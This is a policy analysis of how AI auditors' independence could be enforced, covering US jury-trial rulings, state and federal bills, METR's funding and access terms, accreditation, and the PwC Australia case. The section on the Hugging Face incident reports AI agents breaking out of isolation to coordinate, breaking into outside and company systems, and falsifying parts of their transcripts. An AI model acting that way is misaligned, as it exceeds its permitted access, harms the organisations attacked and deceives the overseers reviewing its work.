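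Fathom praises the bill for creating a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill holds them accountable through their licences but mostly not through lawsuits. Congress could keep the protection from lawsuits for honest IVOs and withdraw it from any IVO that knowingly hid a conflict of interest. This would add little to the penalty for a small IVO, which could not pay large damages, but it would matter to an accounting firm with billions in revenue.

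### Can an agency impose the fine itself?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC couldn't impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the most important factor was the penalty, because civil penalties punish wrongdoing and courts with juries traditionally handled claims of that kind. The close relationship between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the result.

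An AI auditor who lied about a secret payment would have done something very like common-law fraud. If a federal agency fined the auditor in its own proceedings, with power to collect the money, a court would probably overturn the fine.

The Supreme Court allowed a different method in June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four phone companies to pay almost $200 million in total over their handling of customers' location data. The FCC can't collect these penalties itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department must sue and prove the whole case again to a jury. Because of this, the Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC's orders were lawful. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the Court relied partly on the explicit right to a jury in the FCC's statute.

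Congress could copy this method if it wanted the Under Secretary to fine IVOs. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such a law should allow no interest or penalty for non-payment before the trial, and should stop the agency from using the unpaid order against the company in other matters. Under the last condition, the Under Secretary, who also issues licences, would probably have to prove the breach separately before revoking the IVO's licence, instead of relying on the order.

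This method also depends on the Justice Department, which might decline to sue because it has more urgent cases. Companies may refuse payment more often now that they know the orders aren't binding. Congress could let the agency bring its own lawsuits. Congress could also let the accused auditor choose between an agency hearing and a federal court. The Congressional Research Service thinks the AT&T ruling arguably supports giving the accused that choice.

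The FRONTIER Act's penalties for developers avoid the jury-trial problem raised in *Jarkesy* because the US Attorney General or a state attorney general must go to court to collect them. The Court in *Jarkesy* didn't decide whether an agency can revoke a licence or bar an individual without a jury. An auditor can also still agree to pay a penalty, as EY did over the exam cheating.

State agencies have more freedom than federal agencies to impose penalties without a jury because the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to them, though state constitutions have their own jury rights. In 2020 California's Supreme Court held that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law, which the state's Attorney General might use against an AI auditor.

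Both federal and state governments must obey the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. Courts ask whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the seriousness of the offence, while the deterrence calculation raises the fine when the offence is hard to detect. An auditor ordered to pay $50 million for a breach that earned it $5 million would have at least an arguable case that the fine was excessive.

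Federal agencies also normally have only five years to seek a civil penalty, counted from the breach even if the auditor hid it. An auditor that wrote a dishonest report in the first year of a five-year contract could be safe from a fine for it by the time the contract ended.

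## How can independence be enforced before an auditing profession exists?

Legislators could set enforceable rules on AI auditors' financial ties and job offers almost at once, because those rules don't depend on agreement about how to test a model. It will take years longer to develop a way to judge whether an auditor tested thoroughly enough. For now, evaluators mostly police their own independence, and their contracts protect developers' secrets better than the public's interest in an honest report.

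### What accountancy has and AI auditing lacks

An enforcer who doubts an accountant's independence can use institutions that took more than a century to build. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896.

| | Accountancy | Frontier AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Detailed auditing standards and ethics codes | Early standards such as AEF-1, and no consensus on testing |
| Entry qualifications | Exams and supervised experience | None required |
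| Membership that can be lost | A licence or membership needed to audit companies | None for most evaluators |
| Tribunal | State boards, the SEC, FRC tribunals | None for evaluators who aren't accountants |
| Past decisions | Decades of published cases | Almost none |
| Replacement firms | Many for small clients, four for the largest | A handful for all clients |

A legislature could create a tribunal with a single statute, but the tribunal would start without the past decisions that people use to work out what vague rules mean. British accounting firms have known since the King & King case that they can't treat connected companies as separate clients. An AI evaluator reading AB 1405 has no such case to help it judge whether $400,000 of free computing is a relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence.

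### California's dropped audit mandates

The lack of an auditing profession has already been an argument against requiring audits at all. In its July 2026 analysis of SB 813, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several bills that lost an audit requirement in the Legislature. The best known is SB 53, which became the state's frontier AI law in 2025. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General.

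SB 243, on companion chatbots, also became law without the audits that an earlier version required. SB 503, on biased AI in health care, had lost its audit requirement but was still pending. An earlier version of AB 1064, on chatbots for children, required audits, and Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill.

The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. These organizations argued that auditors should not only be third parties but also be certified professionals who follow set standards and face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct". They described the existing system of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards apply and how to hold auditors to account.

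Developers have a fair point, since they would have to show the auditor their secrets, and a careless or biased report could do them serious harm. But the groups made this argument in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill meant to make auditors accountable. California's Senate Judiciary Committee recorded in 2025 that a coalition including TechNet, one of the letter's signatories, also objected to the bill's protections for whistleblowers at audit firms, arguing that existing law was enough. The Business Software Alliance, which made a similar complaint about missing standards, preferred impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves. These groups could have asked for a stronger AB 1405 if they wanted accountable auditors first.

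### Does a mandate create a profession?

Supporters of AB 1405 replied that demand comes first. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the Senate committee that people move to fill a new market once it exists, though it thought the state should help. The argument has some merit, since few researchers will study for an exam or pay dues to a professional body while no law requires anyone to buy their services. Illinois has now given them about 18 months' notice of its first audits.

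Accounting supports this argument less than it appears to. Congress created a lot of work for accountants in the 1930s when it required companies selling securities to have independent audits, but states had already been licensing accountants for decades. Gujarat's pollution audits are closer to the situation in AI. The court order created a market of auditors, and many of them evidently sold made-up readings until the experiment changed who chose, paid and checked them.

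A mandate can probably create auditors, but not honest ones unless enforcement starts at the same time. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in 2024 that government help develop certifications for AI auditors. It also wanted evaluators to show their work, so that others could evaluate them, until there were agreed standards to follow.

### What binds an evaluator today

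Today, an evaluator's most enforceable promises are to the developer. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR's broader Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, and each could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

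A developer could sue METR for breach of contract if METR leaked a secret, but it would be unlikely to sue METR for softening a finding in the developer's favour.

METR's policy on fees is stricter than the law. It takes no payment for assessing developers' risks, according to its *Featured Research* page, but it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using them. These gifts can be large. In March 2026 thieves stole a key to one of METR's accounts and spent three weeks using credits worth about $600,000, which a developer had supplied free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The credits would have cost the developer less than that to provide, but an evaluator with a few dozen staff would struggle to buy them.

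METR deserves some credit for publishing these terms. Readers can discount a report that the developer had to approve, and a false note on independence would be evidence of dishonesty if the truth came out. But METR could change its policy at any time, and no regulator could stop it.

### Who paid to investigate the Hugging Face attack?

METR's hardest test of independence came after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from the non-profit Redwood Research then spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment.

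Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes that OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. They couldn't examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. An investigator who reports honestly on one week can still leave readers with too favourable a picture of the company.

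OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR therefore stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Other evaluators should include the same statement, because readers couldn't find this out for themselves and the statement would be a clear lie if it were false.

The evidence was harder to protect. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts of agents' work. They judged it "completely infeasible" to read everything themselves in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have detected it. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated,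 according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze.

The analysis used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was therefore the subject of the analysis, its funder and the provider of its tool.

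This doesn't show that METR was biased. It couldn't keep the credits as profit, and it published findings embarrassing to OpenAI. If the Illinois Act applied to incident investigations, the gift would probably not count as a financial interest under it. The more serious problem is that OpenAI can refuse METR the access and credits it will want for the next investigation.

Paying for the credits would solve only part of this, and it would be expensive, since the sum is within the range that Brundage and colleagues guess for an entire limited audit. A regulator could instead require the developer to hand over a fixed amount of computing at the start, which the developer couldn't take back if the investigation went badly. The regulator could also set the dates and give investigators a secure way to use another company's model. About a month before its report came out, METR called for independent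 researchers to conduct or at least review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see decisions as staff make them, before anyone can edit the record. But she would also socialize with the people she was assessing, which might make her less independent. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and have long worried that some of them come to adopt the bank's point of view. Rotating evaluators would help, though one who leaves after a year takes with her much of what she has learned about the company.

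A chief executive's promise is also easy to withdraw. The contract could make withdrawal harder by requiring an outside body's consent before the developer removes an evaluator, much as the SEC stopped EY from dismissing its consultants.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton could embarrass a company that hired a friendly auditor, but the accord gives him no power to penalize the company or the auditor.

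### Borrowing the accountants

Some rules could be enforced immediately if accountants worked on these audits, because their disciplinary bodies can already punish them for hiding shares in a developer or lying in an AI audit.

Few accountants could test a frontier model themselves, so they would have to hire people who can. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who relies on an outside expert must consider the expert's competence and objectivity, and ask about interests and relationships that might threaten that objectivity. An accounting firm that hired METR would have to ask about the free credits METR receives. If the firm didn't ask, its regulator could discipline the firm, even without any power over METR. Having accountants hire specialist evaluators is probably the quickest way to bring those evaluators under some form of professional discipline.

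An accountant wouldn't be a good judge of a technical expert's work, because someone who doesn't know how to draw out a model's hidden capabilities can't easily tell when an expert has stopped trying. Accounting firms could recruit and train people with that skill, but that would take years.

The largest accounting firms also have ties to developers. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to businesses, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 staff. The accountants' code usually allows a firm to buy a client's product on normal terms, but it tightly restricts close business relationships such as joint selling. Several of the biggest firms might have to give up other business before they could audit a particular developer.

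### A code written by the regulator

A regulator could write independence rules for all auditors, whatever their profession. California's AB 2023 and SB 1119, two chatbot bills that were moving through the Legislature in July 2026, would have the Attorney General set professional standards for auditors.

An AI regulator could adapt much of the text of existing ethics and independence standards for people who check sustainability reports. Engineers and environmental consultants often do this work, so the board that writes the international accountants' code faced a similar problem. In January 2025 it issued standards for everyone who does the work, including non-accountants. The standards bind non-accountants only where a law or regulator adopts them.

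The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813, arguing that no seven-member commission could know enough to set AI standards across health care, finance, transport and other fields. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review.

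The Chamber was right that testing standards need specialists, but rules on shareholdings and job offers don't. Public comment on those rules might take several months, and enforcement could begin soon after.

The PCAOB shows how fast a regulator can move when a profession has already written the rules. It began work in January 2003 with no auditing standards of its own. On April 16 it adopted the AICPA's existing standards as interim rules, including those on auditing, ethics and independence. The SEC approved them nine days later. The PCAOB then replaced them gradually and didn't adopt a replacement for the quality-control standards until 2024.

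An AI regulator could copy the PCAOB's approach to independence but not its approach to testing, because there are no proven testing standards for the regulator to adopt. It could still punish auditors for keeping incomplete records of their tests, without first deciding how much testing is enough. Test records would also give the people writing standards something to work from.

### Accreditation

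An accreditation body reads the auditor's procedures, watches its staff at work and returns periodically to check again. It can suspend or withdraw accreditation without waiting for a court ruling.

ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard from 2019, sets requirements, including on impartiality, for organisations that check whether other people's claims are true or plausible. It could apply to an auditor checking a developer's safety claims. But the standard is deliberately general, so someone would also have to write a programme for AI audits setting out which claims to check and how. Verifiers of greenhouse gas emissions already work under more specific requirements built on the standard.

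ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is specific to AI but applies only to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A management system is the set of policies and procedures a company uses to handle risk. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but such a certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 42006 does have useful independence rules, because it builds on an older standard for certification bodies. One safeguard the older standard recognises is a two-year wait before someone who advised a client on its management system can take part in that client's audit.

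Illinois or California could require this kind of accreditation fairly soon for the parts of an audit that cover a company's procedures. Accreditation for testing dangerous capabilities would have to wait for the testing standards. Accreditors also have a conflict of interest similar to that of auditors, since auditors generally pay the body that accredits them.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers AI audits in general, including those of systems much simpler than frontier models. The department considered professional certification or registration the most promising way to improve audit quality, but wanted to lay the foundations first. It therefore planned a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information auditors need, along with an £11 million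 fund for new assurance methods.

The voluntary code should be useful to a future tribunal, but until that tribunal exists, an auditor who breaks the code will have little to fear. The government could give the code some force sooner by refusing to buy audits from anyone who hasn't signed it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier audits could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and accreditation makes this more likely if the standard is slow to change. An accreditation body could start by approving auditors only for the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which consists of time-limited audits of particular systems. The highest level requires continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor, which nobody can yet provide.

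### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

Evaluators can be paid from a common fund before an auditing profession exists. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggests government funding or a pooled fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators and proposes government support for new organisations that want to become evaluators.

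A legislature could impose a levy on large developers and begin paying auditors from the resulting fund within a year or so. The fund should cover computing as well as salaries, or evaluators would still have to ask developers for free credits. The levy should be compulsory, because if one developer left a voluntary fund, an evaluator might have to close.

Whoever runs the fund could also choose the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial. The law might let each developer strike one name from a list of three auditors, to protect it from an auditor with ties to a rival.

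Having a regulator assign auditors to developers doesn't increase the number of auditors. In England, a central body chooses auditors and sets the fees for most councils. Only 1% of the audits for 2022–23 were finished by the September 2023 deadline, partly because few firms wanted the work at the fees on offer. An AI regulator with four auditors to assign to six developers could have the same trouble, especially if it set the fee too low.

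Companies that like choosing their own assessor may also oppose having one assigned. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex securities, because the banks that created the securities had been choosing and paying the agencies. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the system. Common funding without assignment might be easier to pass, but developers could still pick the most lenient auditor.

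### Government evaluators as a check

Government testers don't need a fee from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI already test frontier models, and they could repeat a few of a private auditor's tests now if developers agreed. The main weakness is that they need that agreement, because neither has a general legal right to examine a model. A developer can therefore pressure them by refusing access, much as it can pressure a private auditor.

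TNW reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts began work under the European Union's AI Act in June 2026. The panel can issue an alert when a model presents a concrete risk across the EU, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel could compare an audit report with the developer's records and ask about any differences, but it doesn't discipline auditors.

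A government may not welcome a bad audit result if it wants its companies to win the AI race or uses their models in its military. It would therefore be risky to let one public body conduct the audit, check it and punish the auditor.

Government testers could still help the other methods start sooner. For example, if a tribunal judging a METR evaluator didn't have enough impartial experts, it could borrow two from a government institute, provided they hadn't recently worked for METR or the developer and weren't looking for a job at either.

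## How would each route handle the same breach?

If a developer offered its lead auditor a job during the audit, and she left a serious failing out of her report, no single route would allow action against everyone involved. Illinois could fine the developer but not the auditor, while California could remove her firm from its register but couldn't act against the developer under the same law. Combining the routes would close most of these gaps, but several agencies would then be pursuing one small case, and a recent scandal at PwC Australia suggests that such a process can take years.

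### A job offer during the audit

Suppose in spring 2029 an audit firm with 20 staff checks whether a San Francisco developer has followed its safety framework. The framework requires the developer to test every new model's ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it. The lead auditor discovers that the developer released a model in February without the test. The developer's head of safety, who knows about the missing test, offers her a job at $800,000 a year. She negotiates with him for three weeks without telling her firm, leaves the missing test out of her report, and certifies that the developer complied. She starts the job in August.

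The table applies each route to this audit, even though California's register probably won't cover Illinois audits and Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act column assumes that the firm is a licensed IVO. The UK column assumes that a legislature has extended the offence of signing a misleading report to AI audits, and the last column assumes that the lead auditor is an accountant.

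| | Illinois Act | California's AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | UK-style offence | Accountancy discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the job talks forbidden? | No, but the report must disclose them | Yes | Probably, depending on the regulations | No | Yes, unless she leaves the audit |
| Is the omission forbidden? | Yes, but with no penalty for her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who might learn of it? | Attorney General, from a whistleblower | State agency, from a complaint | Under Secretary, from the files or a repeat assessment | Police, from a tip or a regulator | Professional body, from a complaint or inspection |
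| Who could act? | Attorney General | State agency | Under Secretary and federal prosecutors | Prosecutors | Professional body or state board |
| What must they prove? | The developer broke a listed duty | She negotiated during the audit | The certificate was false, and for a conviction that she knew it | She knew the report was misleading, or was reckless | She broke the code |
| What could she lose? | Nothing | Nothing directly | Up to five years in prison | An unlimited fine | Her membership or licence |
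| What could the firm lose? | Nothing | Its registration | Its licence | Nothing, unless the offence covers firms | A fine or limits on its work |
| What could the developer lose? | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Nothing | Up to $1 million a day | Nothing, unless the offer was a bribe | Nothing |

### The case against the developer

In Illinois, the missing test would cause the developer more trouble than the job offer would. Illinois law makes it a violation for a large frontier developer to break its own framework, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty without mentioning the auditor. A published summary claiming full compliance would probably be another violation, because the head of safety knew the claim was false.

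The developer may also have failed to publish a "compliant" audit report, since the report had to disclose the lead auditor's conflicts of interest. And the Attorney General could argue that the audit wasn't independent. If a court accepted all four violations and counted three of them as "subsequent", the penalties could reach $10 million, though the court might treat them all as one episode.

California could rely on its 2025 frontier AI law, which allows a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework.

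Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 30 days to send the Under Secretary a summary of the IVO's key findings. If the developer repeated the clean result while knowing about the missing test, the Attorney General could call that a material omission and seek up to $1 million for each day the omission continued. The developer would reply that it had summarised the report accurately.

None of these claims requires proof that the job offer was a bribe. Prosecutors would need that proof only if they wanted to charge the head of safety. An email from him asking the auditor to forget about the missing test before they discussed salary would be strong evidence. If he had only praised her work and named a figure, prosecutors would struggle to show that he meant to buy her silence.

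### The case against the auditor and her firm

California's agency would find the breach easiest to prove, because AB 1405 bans the negotiations themselves. Emails about salary would be enough, and the agency wouldn't have to show that the offer changed the report. But removal from the register would hurt the firm rather than the lead auditor, who doesn't need to be registered to work for the developer.

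The firm could use its chance to "cure" the problem by withdrawing the report and having someone else redo the audit. That seems fair if the firm knew nothing about the talks. If the firm were also a designated IVO under SB 813, the same agency could consider the conflict and the misleading report when deciding whether to suspend the designation.

The result under the FRONTIER Act depends on which audit she was leading. In the yearly compliance check, her firm would have no licence to lose. In an IVO's assessment, she would have to certify that the report "does not omit any material information". That certificate goes to a federal official, so she could face prison for lying in it.

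If the IVO discovered the omission after she left and decided that its favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a correction to the Under Secretary and the developer. An honest IVO could report itself this way, but the bill doesn't guarantee that it would keep its licence.

A prosecutor using the UK-style offence would treat the job talks as evidence of motive. The prosecutor would need the auditor's notes or a colleague's testimony to show that she knew about the missing test when she signed.

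An accountant would break her profession's rules much earlier. The American accountants' code requires anyone considering a job with an audit client to tell her firm promptly and stop working on the audit, so three weeks of silence would be a breach even if the report were perfect. But if she were a machine-learning researcher who belonged to no professional body, no tribunal could hear the case.

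Under all five routes, the best clue would be her new job, which she could hardly hide. The Illinois report must list everyone who worked on the audit, so a journalist could notice in August that the lead auditor now worked for the developer and ask when the job talks began. In California the report goes only to the client, so outsiders might never learn who led the audit.

### If the developer threatens to replace her firm

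Now suppose nobody offers her a job, and she insists on reporting the missing test. An executive at the developer tells her firm that it will lose next year's contract unless it drops the finding. The firm refuses and loses the contract.

Neither California's agency nor a professional body could do much, because the auditor has done nothing wrong. In Illinois a developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results, and the Attorney General could argue that this includes next year's fee. The argument would be much harder to make if the developer had made the threat over the phone, or had said nothing and chosen another firm.

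The FRONTIER Act doesn't stop a developer from changing IVOs either, but it would make the threat of doing so less effective, because the Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as the developer. The developer would have to apply pressure before the final report arrived.

American securities law deals with a similar problem through disclosure. A public company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and report certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. None of the AI laws has an equivalent. One would be easy to add, and it would alert a regulator to the change even if nobody could prove a threat.

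### If she declares the conflict and carries on

In another version, the lead auditor tells her firm about the job talks, discloses them in the report, and continues to lead the audit. She reports the missing test accurately.

This is probably lawful in Illinois. It would still be a breach in California, where the ban on negotiating has no exception for disclosure. The accountants' code would also require her to leave the audit. The UK-style offence wouldn't apply, because the report isn't misleading.

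If the FRONTIER Act's regulations counted an auditor's job talks as a conflict of interest, nobody could truthfully sign the IVO's certificate while she was on the team. Having disclosed the talks would protect her from a charge of lying about the conflict, but the IVO could lose its licence if it submitted the report anyway. A sensible regulator would just tell the IVO to replace her and have a colleague recheck her work.

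### Leaked tax plans at PwC Australia

Enforcers used several of these routes at the same time in a case at PwC Australia. The case is evidence of how different enforcers act on the same misconduct, but because it concerned tax advice and confidentiality rather than an audit, it can't show whether they would detect a biased audit.

Peter Collins, PwC's head of international tax, joined confidential consultations with the Australian Treasury between 2013 and 2017. He told colleagues about the government's plans to stop multinational companies from shifting profits overseas, and the firm used that information. In January 2023 the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax agents, announced that it had ended his registration. The Irish Times' *Former PwC partner banned for two years in Australia for leaking information* (2023) reports that PwC admitted it should have had specific procedures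 for managing such conflicts of interest.

The scandal grew in May 2023, when the board put internal PwC emails before Parliament, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). PwC Australia's chief executive, Tom Seymour, resigned that month, and the Treasury referred the matter to the federal police. In mid-2023, PwC agreed to sell its government consulting business, which had brought in about a fifth of its revenue, for A$1. The Albany Advertiser's *PwC censured, fined almost $100,000 after tax leak* reports that an accountants' disciplinary tribunal also censured the firm that year and fined it nearly A$100,000.

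Action against Seymour took much longer. On September 9, 2025, the Tax Practitioners Board (2025) announced that it had ended his registration and barred him from reapplying for four years. He had been responsible for supervising Collins and knew that Collins would be in confidential talks with the Treasury. On December 2 the professional body, Chartered Accountants ANZ, suspended his membership for four years and ordered him to pay almost A$25,000 in fines and costs, according to Accounting Times' *CA ANZ fines and suspends former PwC CEO in tax leaks fallout* (2025).

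In October 2025 the board said it had finished the nine cases that followed its first sanctions. It had also ordered PwC to report back every six months, according to *De Cure and the TPB wrap up work on the PwC tax* (Ravlic, 2025). Three days after that article, news broke that the board was again investigating current and former PwC partners. *Tax watchdog launches new probe into current and former PwC partners* (Tadros, 2025) reports that the board expected to finish by 2026 and that the police had so far reviewed 90,000 documents.

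No criminal charges seem to have followed by late 2026. Seymour's two exclusions were still in force, but Collins's two-year ban had ended. PwC can seek some government work, including audits, but a non-compete agreement keeps it out of most consulting, according to a Department of Finance briefing.

### Starting with correction

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining mild and harsh sanctions in an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which should settle most cases. It moves up through warnings and fines if the company keeps breaking the rules, and comes back down if the company reforms. The best-known version puts revoking a licence at the top, above criminal penalties. For AI auditors, the steps could run from correction through suspension to prosecution.

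Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators can be gentle with companies that know harsher sanctions are in reserve. But a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak, because companies don't expect it to use that sanction for an ordinary breach. The FRONTIER Act's mandatory revocation could create this problem.

The pyramid works well for the auditor who declared her conflict. The regulator could order the firm to replace her, then suspend the firm if it refused or repeated the breach the next year.

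Escalation works badly for the auditor who hid her talks about a job. It assumes that the regulator will deal with the same people repeatedly, so a warning now affects what they do later, but she breaks the rules once and leaves the field. The regulator would have to start near its most severe sanctions with her, while asking a firm that knew nothing about the talks only to redo the audit. Braithwaite has since described starting with the mildest response as a presumption, which leaves room for this exception.

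Regulators would need a separate set of escalating sanctions for the developer that threatened to replace its auditor. The FRONTIER Act has no warning, order or fine specifically for developers that threaten their auditors, although a developer that defied an emergency order under the bill could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

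Nobody planned the sanctions at PwC as a pyramid. The board ended Collins's registration at the start and took more than two and a half years to reach the chief executive. The worst damage to the firm was the loss of a fifth of its revenue, which made the professional fines look tiny. That loss came after the emails became public, not after the board's findings in January. This fits another of Ayres and Braithwaite's proposals, to let public-interest groups see what the regulator sees so that the regulator can't quietly go easy on an industry.

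### Punishing the same breach twice

An auditor pursued through several routes could lose her accountancy licence, be fined and then go to prison for the same report. Critics can reasonably call this double punishment, especially when each body sets its sanction without taking the others into account.

Supporters reply that the sanctions have different purposes, since taking away a licence protects future clients while prison punishes a past lie. American courts largely accept this argument. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge bankers whom a regulator had already fined and barred from banking.

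That distinction may not mean much to someone who has lost her career, so each body should take earlier sanctions into account. Seymour's two four-year exclusions mostly overlap. The professional body's decision added the fine, the costs and about three more months of exclusion, assuming the suspension began when the body announced it.

### Agencies that wait for each other

Prosecutors may ask a regulator to delay its investigation so that its interviews don't damage a future trial. A regulator may also prefer to wait for a conviction so that it doesn't have to prove the case itself. Meanwhile, the auditor could continue to sign reports.

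The PwC case partly supports both sides of this argument. The tax board didn't wait for the police, who were still investigating when Collins finished serving his ban. Chartered Accountants ANZ sanctioned Seymour only after the board had, but it then took less than three months and decided the case on written evidence. Waiting for another body's findings can save work if some other body acts first.

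A statute could name the body that acts first and let it suspend an auditor from leading audits while the other bodies investigate. California's law does neither. When the state's agency refers an accountant to the state accountancy board, the board has no deadline for finishing its investigation. The agency can share misconduct reports with "other state agencies", but that phrase probably doesn't include the Illinois Attorney General, so the two states would need a separate agreement to share evidence about the same firm.

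### The cost to a small firm

PwC Australia survived years of overlapping investigations, but a firm with 20 staff might not. It could have to answer a state attorney general, a licensing office and a professional tribunal, which would take its senior staff away from audits. Even if all three eventually cleared it, the firm might run out of money first, and its closure would worsen the shortage of auditors.

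Starting with correction should keep costs low in most cases. In serious cases, agencies could share one set of documents and interviews. A regulator could also restrict only part of a firm's business, much as PwC can bid for government audits but not for most government consulting. For instance, the firm in the invented case could be barred from signing compliance reports for a year but still test models for other auditors.
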